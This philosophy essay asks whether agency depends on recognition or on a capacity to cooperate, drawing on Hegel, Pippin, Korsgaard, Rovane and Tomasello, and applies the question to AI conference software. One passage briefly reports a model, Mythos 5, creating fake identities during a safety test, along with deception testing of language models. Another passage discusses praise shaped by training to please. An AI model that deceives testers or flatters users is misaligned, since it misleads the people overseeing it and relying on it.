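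The argument shows what people who want recognition must give in return, but not that an agent needs recognition. The master chooses to fight and gives orders, so he is acting throughout, even if he is unsatisfied. The hermit may not want anyone to confirm what she is, in which case she doesn't have the master's problem. A social theorist still has to explain why someone without recognition would lack part of what agency is.

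### A status and a competence

In *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, Pippin (2008) reads Hegel as holding a social theory of agency. On this theory, being an agent depends on how someone relates to and directs herself, but it also requires the right sort of engagement with other people and recognition by them. Agency is then a status that exists only in others' acknowledgement of it.

On a view like Pippin's, action in the full sense resembles bidding at an auction more than it resembles raising a hand, because it depends on recognition by others. A woman who raises her hand in the saleroom makes a bid because the people there treat raised hands as bids. She couldn't make a bid by raising her hand alone in the room the next morning, even with the same sum in mind.

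Axel Honneth, the best-known contemporary theorist of recognition, also starts from Hegel, but he asks how recognition supports a healthy relation to oneself. He describes three forms of recognition. Love gives people self-confidence, legal respect gives them self-respect, and appreciation of their contributions gives them self-esteem. Pippin (2008), in *Hegelian sociality*, a chapter of the same book, replies that Hegel was asking how freedom is possible and wasn't mainly concerned with psychological harm. Pippin doesn't think a free life has to include being loved, respected and esteemed.

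A functional theorist can accept most of what Honneth says about self-confidence, because it concerns what people need to develop and flourish. Pippin's claim is harder to accept because it is constitutive. Giles summarises it in *What Hegel Missed About Recognition* as the claim that a person's relations to family, civil society and the state are criteria for being free.

Pippin (2014), discussing Honneth, compares agency with language. The capacity for language is a capacity for a kind of social interaction, and he takes the capacity for agency to be primarily, though not exclusively, a capacity for social engagement. This comparison supports the claim that agents need a social ability, which is a weaker view than the one the auction suggests. The hermit hasn't lost her language by living alone, and her chance copy could speak it as well as she can. Similarly, Pippin notes that Hegel's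 main examples of freedom are friendship and love, and someone can be very capable of friendship without having a friend. But nobody has ever acknowledged the copy as anything, so if agency is a status that exists only in acknowledgement, the copy doesn't have it. Pippin has to rely on this idea of a status to show that agents need actual recognition.

Stephen Darwall's theory of the second-person standpoint emphasises ability more. Suppose the lost walker is about to leave the hermit's hut without washing up. The hermit could hide his boots until he does it, or she could tell him that he owes it to her. Hiding his boots would only put pressure on him, whereas telling him would give him what Darwall calls a second-person reason, which depends on her authority to make the demand. When she makes it, she assumes that he can hold himself and others to norms they share. Darwall calls this ability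 second-personal competence, and he thinks we assume that people have it whenever we resent what they do.

Making such a demand involves mutual recognition. The walker has to accept that she is entitled to ask, or she would just be putting pressure on him again. She, in turn, has to treat him as able to see that she is entitled. But they needn't recognise each other as equals. A soldier and his commanding officer recognise each other even though only the officer gives orders.

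Darwall's theory fits the view that agents need an ability to answer to others, because the hermit had that ability before anyone visited her. However, it is mainly a theory of moral accountability. It explains what she needs in order to hold others accountable, but doesn't imply that she needed the same ability to act alone, for example when she mended the roof.

### The judge who gives up judging

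Many readers think that Hegel's recognition is fundamentally the authority Darwall describes. Terry Pinkard, for instance, thinks each side in the fight is trying to make its own projects authoritative for the other. Stern disagrees, and his main evidence is a scene several hundred pages later. A wrongdoer confesses to someone who has been condemning him, and expects a confession in return, because the judge is no better than he is. The judge refuses and keeps condemning him, but eventually the judge's "hard heart" breaks and they forgive each other.

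There are two ways to forgive someone. Ruth may think she has a right to hold Sam to account for ruining the front door, but choose not to. Or she may remember what she did to the window frames and realise that she is in no position to judge him. Stern thinks Hegel means the second kind of forgiveness. The wrongdoer and the judge recognise each other as fellow sinners, and each gives up the claim to judge the other. They still see each other as persons, since we would hardly call an animal or a god a sinner.

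Stern therefore thinks the fight was about being seen as more than a living thing, not about authority over the opponent. He accepts that recognition can involve authority, as it does when Hegel discusses property owners, but denies that it must. He uses Darwall's original theory, which Darwall has since widened to include love.

If Stern is right, recognising people as persons is different from being able to hold them to what they undertake. Two people could have all the recognition that Hegel values most and still not be partners, because partnership includes being able to complain. Stern's interpretation also counts against the idea that recognition creates what it recognises. When the judge finally admits that he is a sinner like the wrongdoer, he is admitting something that was already true while he denied it.

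### Agents whom others refused to recognise

Recognition can confer a status or respond to one. A student has no degree until a university confers one. When we notice that a colleague speaks good French, we respond to something she could already do. A driving licence involves both. The examiner responds to the candidate's ability to drive, and the licence gives her a permission that the ability alone didn't. If the authorities revoke the licence, she can still drive but is no longer allowed to.

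In Arto Laitinen's theory, to recognise something is to respond with adequate regard to features that matter. Recognition needn't be mutual, since we can give an animal or a landscape adequate regard without its knowing. In his work on Hegel, Laitinen also argues that recognising someone as a free agent isn't enough to make them one, because a free agent must have real control and real alternatives.

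The most serious difficulty for the conferring view is that people have acted as agents while others refused to recognise them. Enslaved people planned escapes, organised revolts and secretly taught one another to read, while the law treated them as property. If agency were a status that depended on recognition, their owners' refusal to recognise them would seem to have deprived them of it.

A defender of Pippin can answer that enslaved people recognised one another. They did, and no theory should count only the owner's opinion. But a captive with no one left to recognise them can still plan an escape.

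The owners may also have recognised enslaved people in practice while denying it in words. Someone who advertises a reward for a runaway assumes that the runaway is following a plan. Honneth finds a similar thought in an early version of Hegel's account of the struggle for recognition, in which the two sides discover by fighting that they have already recognised each other as having certain claims. This is a good reply to the view that owners saw only objects. But such recognition is compatible with slavery, so it can't be the kind that Hegel thought the master and the bondsman lacked. The advertisement also responds to something the runaway has already done.

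A better reply is to separate agency from freedom. According to an essay in The Philosopher, we can be truly free only if others recognise us, though we can still strive without recognition. A woman whose owner can cancel her marriage, sell her children and ignore any agreement she makes lacks something that her own determination can't supply. This seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that acting requires recognition and keeping only the claim that some important things we do, such as marrying, depend on others accepting that we have done them.

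The view that recognition confers agency also has trouble explaining what slave owners got wrong. If recognition creates agency, an owner who withholds it hasn't overlooked anything. A defender could say that the owner unjustly withheld a status he owed to the people he enslaved, but would then have to explain why he didn't owe it to his plough as well. The obvious reason is what those people could already think, want and do.

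The other main difficulty is that the requirement looks circular. If Ruth is an agent only because Sam recognises her, and Sam is an agent only because Ruth recognises him, neither seems able to become an agent, because each must be recognised by someone who is already one. Fichte's summons faces a similar problem, because a request can only summon someone who already understands what a request is.

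One answer is that two individuals could become agents at the same time by recognising each other, as a wedding makes two people spouses. But the couple must already be able to understand and make their vows, so the comparison shows how recognition can turn existing agents into agents of another kind. Another answer is that we are all born among people who already recognise one another. This explains how each new person joins the community, but not how its first members became agents.

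Honneth suggests that recognition begins as emotional responsiveness, before any judgement about who counts. If so, the first recognisers need feelings and some ability to respond to others, but they don't yet need to be persons who can answer for what they do. This breaks the circle, but the social theorist must then admit that simpler agents come first. The theorist can still hold that recognition helps turn these simpler agents into person-level agents.

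It therefore seems best to treat recognition like the driving licence. People respond to an ability someone already has, and their response gives her a standing she can use with them. The hermit can act for reasons without this standing, but she can't be anybody's partner until someone accepts her as one.

### Agency as a licence

Sociologists have proposed a conferring view that doesn't rely on Hegel. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) describe agency as a social status, "a socially granted license to issue actions", that is acquired and monitored in social practices. They classify agents by the abilities others attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. On this view, the research question is when people start to treat AI systems as agents.

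Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, use this approach to criticise AI research for treating agency as something an individual system has. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and is inseparable from holding one another accountable, so it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is increasing. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take the kind of view that Timaite and Castelle oppose. They describe agency as a capacity to act on the world and on, or with, other agents, and say that AI systems can exercise some degree of it.

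They check six definitions from the 1990s for six elements. Three elements concern flexibility: controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. The other three concern accountability: being open to praise or blame, being entitled to act, and being obliged to act. All six definitions include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anything else. He thought an autonomous system should anticipate what others will do, and that one system could expect another to return a favour. Even the definition by Wooldridge and Jennings, which requires social ability, is judged to include no element of accountability.

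This criticism is right that the definitions don't cover what anyone may hold a system accountable for. But this omission is a mistake only if accountability is part of agency, and engineers could reasonably reply that they were defining something else. A company that wants to know whether its software will keep working when a website changes is asking about flexibility, and would take questions about accountability to a lawyer.

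Timaite and Castelle also discuss researchers who test language models for deception by giving a model a goal, assuming that it ought to follow instructions, and then looking for hidden intentions. Timaite and Castelle conclude that such models are agents, but only for the people who study them in this way. As with the light switch, whether something is an agent would then depend on who is describing it. Testers may well read too much into a model's output. But the fake identities that Mythos 5 created during a safety test existed regardless of what its testers believed about it, and we need to explain how the identities came about.

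The authors also worry about "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their software. They could object that this shifts accountability away from the people who should bear it. But we also want to say that the company's story may be false, and that it remains false even if advertising convinces everyone. To say this, we need facts about the system, and about who controls it, that don't depend on what people attribute to it.

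The licensing view works better as an account of permission than of agency. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. Losing permission presumably did not make the cars drive any worse. Authorities could also license the conference system to sign hotel contracts up to a certain sum, and could require somebody to insure it. If agency is such a licence, they could make the software an agent by granting the licence and end its agency a week later by revoking it.

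Anicker and colleagues put some limits on this, arguing that "not all entities can grant agency". A company's declaration that its own product is an agent therefore doesn't settle whether it is one. But someone must have the power to grant the first licences, and if that power also comes only from a licence, the account is circular in the same way as Hegel's.

Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent, consider it truly answerable, or give it a gift and expect one back. The last question is clever because gifts carry unwritten obligations. The lecturer could easily program her software to send a card every December, but she would still find it odd to feel let down if none came.

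### A circle that machines can't enter

Higgins (2021), in *Inside the Canny Valley*, also treats recognition as constitutive, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about machines. He thinks being human consists in recognising others and being recognised by them, and supports this with Martin Heidegger's analysis of everyday activity. For example, an academic uses a laptop in an office to write a paper, for the sake of being an academic. Every such chain of purposes ends in a way of being somebody, such as an academic or a parent, and other people's expectations partly determine what that means. We are therefore involved with others even when we are alone. Higgins also takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the idea that whatever each of us does adds to what human beings can do.

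This explains why the hermit is no exception. She mends her roof in a world full of tools and roles that come from other people. But Higgins thinks a robot that looked and behaved exactly like a human being would face a nearly insurmountable obstacle. We ordinarily accept one another as human without thinking about it. Once we knew the robot was artificial, we would start to question what it did and attribute even slight oddities to its having been manufactured.

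This argument proves little about agency, since cats aren't human and they act. Higgins suggests that someone who could naturally run a hundred metres in five seconds would be at the limits of what counts as human, but we would still expect her to keep a promise to meet us on Friday. He also likens our likely reaction to artificial beings to racism and sexism, and thinks this bias will probably fade. So the obstacle looks like a fault in the people doing the recognising, and gives us no reason to think that the robot lacks anything.

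Higgins and the sociologists reach different conclusions, but both think that an entity's membership depends on how others regard it. If nobody knew that the robot was artificial, it could live among us unquestioned until a doctor took an X-ray. Its position would then change, although the robot itself had not. The sociologists think that institutions can grant membership by decision, while Higgins thinks it rests on habits that no decision can quickly alter. We cannot tell from either view whether the people who grant or refuse membership are responding to anything about the entity itself.

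People sometimes recognise machines without asking for recognition in return. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, discusses American soldiers in Iraq who grew attached to their bomb-disposal robots. The soldiers risked their lives to rescue the robots, gave some of them names and badges, and held funerals for others. The philosopher Nolen Gertz explains this as solidarity, since the robots were doing a soldier's job. Juchniewicz objects that a cash machine does a bank clerk's job, but hardly anyone would risk their life for one.

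She prefers to explain it by the robots' vulnerability and resistance. They can be destroyed, but only by violence, and this can move people to protect them. Following Laitinen, she calls this adequate regard, which the robot doesn't have to know about or return.

The soldiers' feelings and the danger they faced were real. But Juchniewicz takes the idea of resistance from Honneth, who meant the resistance of someone with expectations about how others should treat him. A robot's armour offers only physical resistance, as a safe does. If recognition must respond to relevant features, as Laitinen says, we have to ask whether the robot has any that call for the treatment it received. A funeral can express grief, or gratitude for the lives a machine saved, without showing that the machine was a comrade.

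### Recognition from a system trained to give it

When the lecturer shows the conference system her finished programme, its reply describes her choice of speakers as unusually thoughtful. If its training rewarded answers that pleased people, it might have produced the same reply for any programme. The compliment would then be worth even less to her than the bondsman's submission was to the master, because the bondsman could have kept fighting instead.

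Training alone doesn't make recognition worthless. Parents train their children to say thank you, and the children often grow up to mean it. The worth of recognition depends on whether it would change if the thing it is about were different. A conference organiser whose programme was praised by an artificial system could give the system a bad programme, without saying whose it was, and see whether it noticed that two talks on the same subject were at the same time. If it reliably notices such problems, its praise is some evidence of the quality of her work.

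This still wouldn't be recognition of *her*. The system accepts her decisions about the programme, but it would accept them from anyone who had her password. The master could solve his problem by recognising the bondsman, because the bondsman was already a competent judge. Treating the software with more respect wouldn't be enough to solve hers. The software would also have to be able to judge what she may reasonably ask of it, and to refuse her when she asks for more. If the manufacturer has written in a refusal as a fixed rule, she learns only about the manufacturer from it. A refusal would be better evidence of judgement if the system could explain it, and reversed it when she showed that the explanation was mistaken.

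Recognition that is worthless in this sense can still affect people. Canivez points out in *Pathologies of recognition* that the desire for recognition can make people easy to manipulate, as when citizens feel recognised by a nationalist leader who talks about their country's power. A company could exploit the same desire with a product that made its customers feel understood. Juchniewicz reports Rosalie Waelen's argument that people who believe a technology can respect them may also suffer if it fails to, for instance when a face-recognition system misclassifies them. These effects depend on what people believe about the system, so feeling recognised by it is poor evidence that it recognises anyone.

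## Is governing oneself the same capacity as cooperating with others?

Someone who keeps a resolution has, in a way, persuaded another person, herself a day later, to carry out her plan. If this is more than a figure of speech, anyone who can stick to a plan already has the capacity to cooperate and uses it on herself. Korsgaard (2009) makes an argument of this kind in *Self-Constitution*, drawing on Plato and Kant. The argument doesn't depend on anyone else's recognition, so it could show that even the hermit uses a social ability when she mends her roof alone.

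Korsgaard hopes to prove that every agent must respect the humanity of others. The part of her argument that bears on cooperation goes roughly like this.

1. To act is to unify oneself under a principle. When a mere impulse moves someone, something happens in her, but she doesn't do anything.
2. The principle must bind her later self too, because a plan that she might drop at any moment for no reason doesn't unify her.
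3. A reason can bind her later self only if it has force for more than the self who first had it. It must be public, or shareable. A private reason has force only for its owner.
4. To act with someone else, she needs reasons that have force for both of them, and these are again shareable reasons.
5. So governing herself and cooperating with others take the same ability.

By Monday evening the hermit has patched half the roof. She expects snow on Wednesday, so she resolves to finish on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning she is warm in bed and would rather read.

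Suppose a hermit decides on Monday to mend her roof on Tuesday. If her reason had force only for her Monday self, then on Tuesday she could treat it as a fact about somebody who used to want a dry floor. Foreseeing this on Monday, she would have to manage her later self like an unwilling stranger, perhaps by leaving her book on the roof so that she has to climb up. But if the reason is that snow will come through the hole, it counts on both days. On Tuesday she can look at the sky, see that the reason still holds, and fetch the ladder. She can also give the reason to a lost walker who is staying until Thursday, and he can act on it just as she can, although neither he nor her Tuesday self did Monday's thinking.

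Korsgaard describes joint action in similar terms. *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (Walden, 2018) discusses her example of a teacher and a student arranging to meet. Each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on her own decision, so that they can look for a time that suits both. If either fails to turn up, both have failed to do what they set out to do.

### Does acting need a principle?

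Korsgaard supports the first step by comparing a person to a state. Garnett explains the comparison in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If Canada's foreign minister demands it, Canada itself is making the demand, because its constitution gives her that role. Korsgaard thinks a person likewise acts as a whole only when her desires have gone through her reason, and that if the stronger of two conflicting desires simply wins, she has observed the conflict rather than acted.

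On this view, the hermit can still be acting when she breaks her rule about reading for two hours. Korsgaard says that agents who fall short of their principles are defective but still agents, just as a house with a hole in the roof is still a house.

But people sometimes act wholeheartedly without a principle. Garnett borrows a case from Harry Frankfurt in which a mother concludes that she ought to give her child up for adoption, but can't sign the papers when the time comes. She wants to keep *this* child and wants to act on that wish, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons and isn't adopting a policy for mothers in her position. It is hard to see why we should deny that she acts. Hinchman, in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), likewise denies that agents have to identify with a principle.

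Having a principle doesn't guarantee much unity either. Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window, but on his way to look at it he meets a friend and follows him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without a beer or a book and unable to study. Garnett points out that Jeremy may be faithfully following the principle of always doing what he most wants at the moment. Korsgaard therefore needs a stronger kind of unity, and a separate argument that acting requires it. Something can require some unity without requiring much, as Frank Gehry's deliberately disjointed home in Santa Monica is still a house, though a pile of bricks isn't.

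These objections weaken the first step as a claim about all action, but they do less damage to the rest of the argument, which is about agents who govern themselves over time. Such an agent needs something that lasts from Monday to Tuesday, even if it is only her love for this particular hut.

### The consistent egoist

The third step is harder to defend. Korsgaard herself distinguishes two laws that might govern an agent. Kant's categorical imperative requires agents to act only on maxims (policies of doing something for the sake of some end) that they can will as universal laws. The moral law, as Korsgaard calls it, requires them to act only on maxims that all rational beings could follow together in a workable system of cooperation. A consistent egoist can obey the categorical imperative while ignoring the moral law.

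A man who thinks that everyone should pursue their own interests might resolve today to finish his tax return tomorrow, because a fine would cost him money, and then finish it as planned. He accepts that you have the same kind of reason to look after your money, but he doesn't see this as a reason for him to help you. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (2000) criticises his principle, on which rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their own desires. In *Self-Constitution*, she shows that such a man can try to kill a rival without contradicting himself. Two rivals want the same object, and one thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. To be consistent, he must accept that the other has a reason to shoot him. He does, concludes that they are at war, and tries to shoot first.

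Korsgaard answers that someone whose reasons are all private will end up at war with himself as well. She takes her example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit an estate when he is older and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to be a conservative by then. So he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. In Korsgaard's view, he treats his older self's reasons as obstacles, much as the rivals treat each other's, and he fails as an agent because of this inner conflict.

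*Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell, 2010) explains that he has another option. His wife is supposed to hold him to the plan by holding herself to it, and Korsgaard asks why he can't do the same. He could examine the views he expects to have and decide whether they are justified. If they are, he should reconsider the plan now, and if they aren't, he should resolve to stand by it. Either way, he would be reasoning with his older self rather than just trying to outwit him.

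Governing oneself looks most like cooperating with others in this case, because the older man is nearly a stranger to his younger self. But plotting against one's future self can also be a way of governing oneself well, as when someone gives a friend her car keys before a party and tells him not to return them until morning. Garnett similarly argues that a virtuous person with good evidence that she will lose her moral judgement may have a duty to limit the damage in advance.

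He also alters the nobleman's story so that private reasons serve every purpose for which Korsgaard wants public ones. Suppose reading socialist books has only strengthened the young man's old-fashioned belief that a nobleman must care for his own serfs. He now thinks each nobleman has a reason to give his inheritance to his serfs. This reason is private. Korsgaard compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are all much alike although each of us must have our own. The nobleman's reason doesn't require him to do anything for anyone else's serfs, but it applies to him at sixty as much as at twenty. If he later keeps the land, he will be irrational by a standard he accepts today.

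Similarly, the egoist's reason for finishing his tax return will still be a reason for him tomorrow, but it isn't a reason for you. A reason can hold throughout one person's life without holding for anyone else, so the third step doesn't follow.

A person can even govern himself well while failing to cooperate with others. Chappell discusses Paul Gauguin, who in the usual telling left his family to paint in Tahiti. If he cared most deeply about painting, leaving may have made him more unified even though it let down the people who relied on him. Chappell suggests in Korsgaard's defence that people who are both deeply wicked and highly effective are rare outside fiction. Even if that is true, there should be no such people if the two capacities are the same.

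### Which reasons are "my own"?

Korsgaard's best reply is that the egoist doesn't know who he is yet. He wants to share reasons only with himself, but on her view he becomes someone in particular only by choosing, so he can't use "my own reasons" to decide which reasons to consider in the first place. Walden compares the egoist's plan to intending to walk two feet to the left of wherever you end up walking.

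Walden thinks she needs a stronger claim, that *every* attempt to restrict the circle is defective in this way. Otherwise the egoist could let in a few friends and exclude everyone else. But he argues that the circularity is harmless. Suppose two homesteaders have each started building a house on prairie where nobody has marked the property lines. One suggests putting up a duplex. The other can say she would rather work on her own house, because she knows well enough what counts as hers, even though she has barely begun it and hasn't decided where it will end. Similarly, even if the egoist hasn't settled everything about who he will become, he can decide never to deliberate jointly with a man called Felix.

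A boundary can exist without being sharp. We can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with a quarter of a million hairs clearly isn't bald. Felix may be just as clearly outside the boundary.

Walden's criticisms are mainly about morality. They show that an agent can refuse to share reasons with others, but they don't settle whether every agent is able to share them. Agency could include the capacity to cooperate even if some agents refuse to use it, so Korsgaard's reply may still help. If nothing about the self fixes in advance whose reasons can count, then someone who can act on yesterday's reasons when she no longer feels like it may have most of what she needs to act on another person's reasons.

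She doesn't have all of it, though. The hermit remembers what worried her the day before and still wants most of the same things, but to work with the walker she has to find out what he wants, make herself understood, and notice when he has misunderstood. The Crusoe who has been alone since infancy can keep to his rule about long notches when he is tired of it, but he may have no idea that there are other minds, and he wouldn't know how to begin if someone proposed lifting a log together. Bratman's planners who can't share intentions would be in a similar position. They could let a reason outweigh a present inclination, which is one ingredient of cooperation, but they would lack several others.

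An earlier argument does not appeal to one's later self. According to Walden, Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* that reasons are public, by analogy with Wittgenstein's argument that language is public. Joshua Gert and R. Jay Wallace have criticised her argument, and the lifelong Crusoe is a problem for it too. Walden thinks it fails because Korsgaard starts from an individualistic picture, in which agency means making a difference in the world that is truly one's own. He proposes that a person's agency depends on whether others can interpret her. This makes other people part of agency from the start, but the dependence needs its own defence, since Crusoe seems to make sense of what he is doing without an interpreter.

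### Why be an agent?

The egoist might also not care whether he counts as an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is supposed to be essential to agency but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible. If Korsgaard tells the egoist that he isn't an agent unless he shares reasons with others, he can answer that he is happy to be a shmagent. Philosophers often explain the objection by comparing agency to chess. The rules of chess determine how a bishop moves, but they don't give you a reason to play chess rather than something else.

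Constitutivists, who try to derive norms from the nature of action, usually answer that we can't opt out of being agents. For Korsgaard, choosing not to act is itself a kind of action. A shmagent who asks why he should be an agent is asking for a reason, which is part of what agents do. Enoch replies that being unable to opt out of an activity doesn't give us a reason to do it well. A prisoner forced to play chess may have no reason to try to win.

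Other philosophers think that constitutivists don't need to meet the demand. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nothing has a reason to be an agent. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides exaggerate the objection's force because they misunderstand where the norms of agency get their authority.

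Enoch's question is about authority, so it can't show that agents lack the capacity to cooperate. The usual answer, that we can't avoid choosing, doesn't show that they have it either. The hermit kept making choices for thirty years without cooperating. To show that the ability to cooperate is also inescapable, Korsgaard would have to show that choosing already involves it, which is the disputed step. The shmagent is also useful for testing definitions of agency. If he plans, keeps his resolutions and corrects his mistakes, and only declines to treat your reasons as his own, then calling him a non-agent just reflects how someone uses the word, without adding to what we know about him.

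### Rovane's persons

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane defines persons as agents who can engage with one another *as* agents. An agent does this when it tries to influence another without hindering the other's agency, for example by offering a reason that the other can assess for itself. If the hermit tells the walker that the river has washed away the lower path, the walker can weigh this and choose a different route. If she turned the signpost round instead, he might take the same route, but she would have bypassed his judgement.

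Rovane thinks that thoughts and intentions belong to one person when there is a commitment to bring them into a rational whole, by removing contradictions, ranking aims and acting on the overall judgment. A human life usually contains one such commitment, but it doesn't have to, so she doesn't equate persons with human beings. Several people who deliberated as one could form a group person with its own point of view. A single human being could also contain several persons, each with separate projects and able to discuss them with you.

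This definition allows for simpler agents that can't engage with anyone, so it supports a social account of persons, but not of all agents. As an account of persons, it does better than Korsgaard's argument because it doesn't have to derive the ability to deal with others from the ability to deal with oneself.

It also suggests that these are different abilities. If Ruth discovers that she believes both that the gable needs one coat and that it needs two, she has a contradiction to resolve. If she believes it needs one and Sam believes it needs two, both may be rational. She can follow his argument from his point of view and still disagree. They can then agree to paint the second coat because Sam would worry without it. Working with Sam requires Ruth to reason from a point of view she doesn't share, which she needn't do to make up her own mind. On Rovane's view, if they pooled *all* their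 deliberation, they would become one person and so would no longer be partners.

### Laukyte's argument from companies

If a group can be a person, then a person doesn't need a human body, and software might qualify too. Laukyte (2017) makes this argument in *Artificial agents among us*, drawing on Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents. Although a company isn't human, we treat it as an agent with rights and responsibilities because of what it can do. An artificial system that could do the same things would therefore be what Laukyte calls an agent proper.

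Such an agent must first be rational. It needs states that represent how things are and states that motivate it, and it must act to bring how things are into line with its motivations. It must also be interactive. Laukyte thinks we can ascribe responsibility and personhood to such an agent when it can deal sensibly with others. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is at stake, and have control over what it does. A military robot that comes across a child about to shoot at civilians faces such a choice, whether or not it can judge what is at stake. To be a person, it must be a competent party to a system of obligations, which means knowing what others expect of it and what it may expect of them.

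Laukyte's requirement of interaction is very weak. Anything that acts meets it, because every environment contains others whom the action may affect. Even a hermit with a smoking chimney would meet it. The ability to take part in a system of obligations is much closer to what cooperation requires, but Laukyte requires that ability only for personhood.

The comparison with companies is least helpful on judgement. List and Pettit think a company can judge right and wrong through its members, but software has no members. Laukyte grants that artificial agents don't yet do the practical reasoning that such judgement requires, but sees nothing to stop future ones from learning it. Laukyte adds that we can already interpret their behaviour *as if* they reasoned, but this doesn't show that they do, since Dennett's intentional stance can be applied even to a light switch.

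The concession dates from 2017, and systems like the lecturer's conference software now at least produce what looks like practical reasoning. Laukyte's conditional claim doesn't depend on whether that reasoning is real. If a system really can judge, control what it does and keep track of obligations, it is hard to see why being nonhuman should count against it when we overlook the same fact about companies.

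### What the accounts ask of the conference system

Suppose the lecturer and her software agree on Monday that the last session will end by four, because the main speaker has a train to catch. By Thursday, two other speakers have asked for longer slots. If the software grants each request as it arrives, it is behaving like Jeremy. If it refuses them even after the main speaker has changed to a later train, it is only obeying an old instruction. To govern itself in anything like Korsgaard's sense, it has to keep to four o'clock while the reason for it holds and reconsider when it no longer does. The lecturer can test this by telling the software that the main speaker is taking a later train and seeing whether it reconsiders.

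The software literally depends on shareable reasons. The hermit still remembers Monday's worry on Thursday, but the software's model reads the record afresh, so Monday's reason has to be in that record. A different model or the lecturer's assistant could read it there and act on it just as well. Going from sharing reasons with one's later self to sharing them with other people is therefore a smaller step for the software than for the hermit. But a reason can be readable without having any force for the reader, as when the system repeats a note and then ignores it.

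On Rovane's and Laukyte's accounts, the system must also be able to answer someone else's reasons. Suppose one of the speakers objects that finishing at four leaves no time for questions. The system should be able to see why this matters to her, tell her whether it changes anything, and perhaps suggest starting half an hour earlier. It would fail if it ignored her, and also if it agreed with whatever she said, because then she would have no second point of view to deal with.

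It may be unclear what has to pass these tests. A company might use the same model in two systems, each working for a rival conference that wants the main hall. By Rovane's standard, the systems could be two agents if each tried to make its own plans coherent and bargained with the other over the hall. Several different models could also be one agent if they settled everything in a single deliberation.

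Korsgaard's argument doesn't mention neurons or silicon. She does say that human agents are self-conscious, and someone may doubt that software is. But self-consciousness matters in her argument because it lets us notice an inclination and ask whether to act on it. If a system can do that, and its answer affects what it does next, her argument gives no further reason to ask what the system is made of.

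## What do apes, children and solitary animals show?

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who gives apes and young children the same tasks, thinks our ancestors could plan long before they could share plans. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he describes four kinds of agency that emerged one after another on the way to human beings, and only the last involves cooperating as we do. If he is right, governing oneself and cooperating with others probably take different abilities, since otherwise we would expect any animal that could make a plan and keep to it to be able to share one too.

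### From lizards to people

Squirrels evolved to hide nuts for the winter, but evolution can't have fixed in advance where a particular squirrel should put a particular nut. Tomasello told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape that animals have evolved the ability to make such decisions themselves. They use a feedback loop in which the animal has a goal, perceives whether the world matches it, and acts if it doesn't. Tomasello's daughter, then eleven, applied the idea to traffic lights. A light that changes on a timer is "a dumb machine", but one with a camera could turn green for the longest queue.

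The simplest agents in Tomasello's scheme have one loop of this kind, and later ones add levels of control above it. He picks living animals to represent each stage, and *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, an emptywheel blog commentary on his book, lists them.

| Kind of agency | Ancestors who first had it | Living representatives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Pursuing a goal flexibly and attending to whatever bears on it |
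| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | Forming a plan and considering options before acting |
| Rational | Early apes | Great apes | Comparing plans and working out why one has failed |
| Socially normative, or shared | Early humans | Young children, then adults | Forming goals with others and regulating the work together |

Tomasello counts a lizard as an agent because it has to leave its hiding place, go where there are insects, and pick one out. The tiny worm *C. elegans* just moves about, and food either enters its mouth or doesn't, so he doesn't count it as an agent. At the third stage, which he calls rational agency, an ape that has learned to handle a set of blocks may try to find out what is wrong with one that doesn't behave like the rest. The ape can't state its reasons, so its rational agency falls short of the person-level kind.

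Other researchers think agency began earlier. Tomasello says that organisms without a nervous system probably have no goals, though he admits this is speculation. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent of a very limited sort, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects to starting with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates behave in quite sophisticated ways. This disagreement doesn't help the view that agency requires the capacity to cooperate, because even the latest of these starting points is hundreds of millions of years old. Tomasello dates human collaboration to the last million years, when people began to depend on one another for food.

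At the earlier stages, other animals matter mainly as rivals. According to a summary of *The Evolution of Agency*, mammals came to form plans because they competed with other goal-pursuing animals. Apes also keep track of what their rivals know. In an experiment that Tomasello says changed his mind about chimpanzees, a subordinate could see food that a barrier hid from a dominant chimpanzee, and she behaved as though she knew the other couldn't see it. She was reasoning about another mind to get the food for herself.

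### A partner who stops

*Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees to find out whether apes can also share a goal. Each child and chimpanzee took part in four activities with a human adult, some of them problems they had to solve together and the others social games. At a set point in each activity, the adult stopped taking part. Every child communicated with him at least once to try to get him to resume, but no chimpanzee ever did. The children were perhaps trying to restore a shared goal.

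Three chimpanzees is a very small sample. They also showed no interest in the social games, so it is hardly surprising that they didn't ask for more, and only their silence during the problem-solving matters much as evidence.

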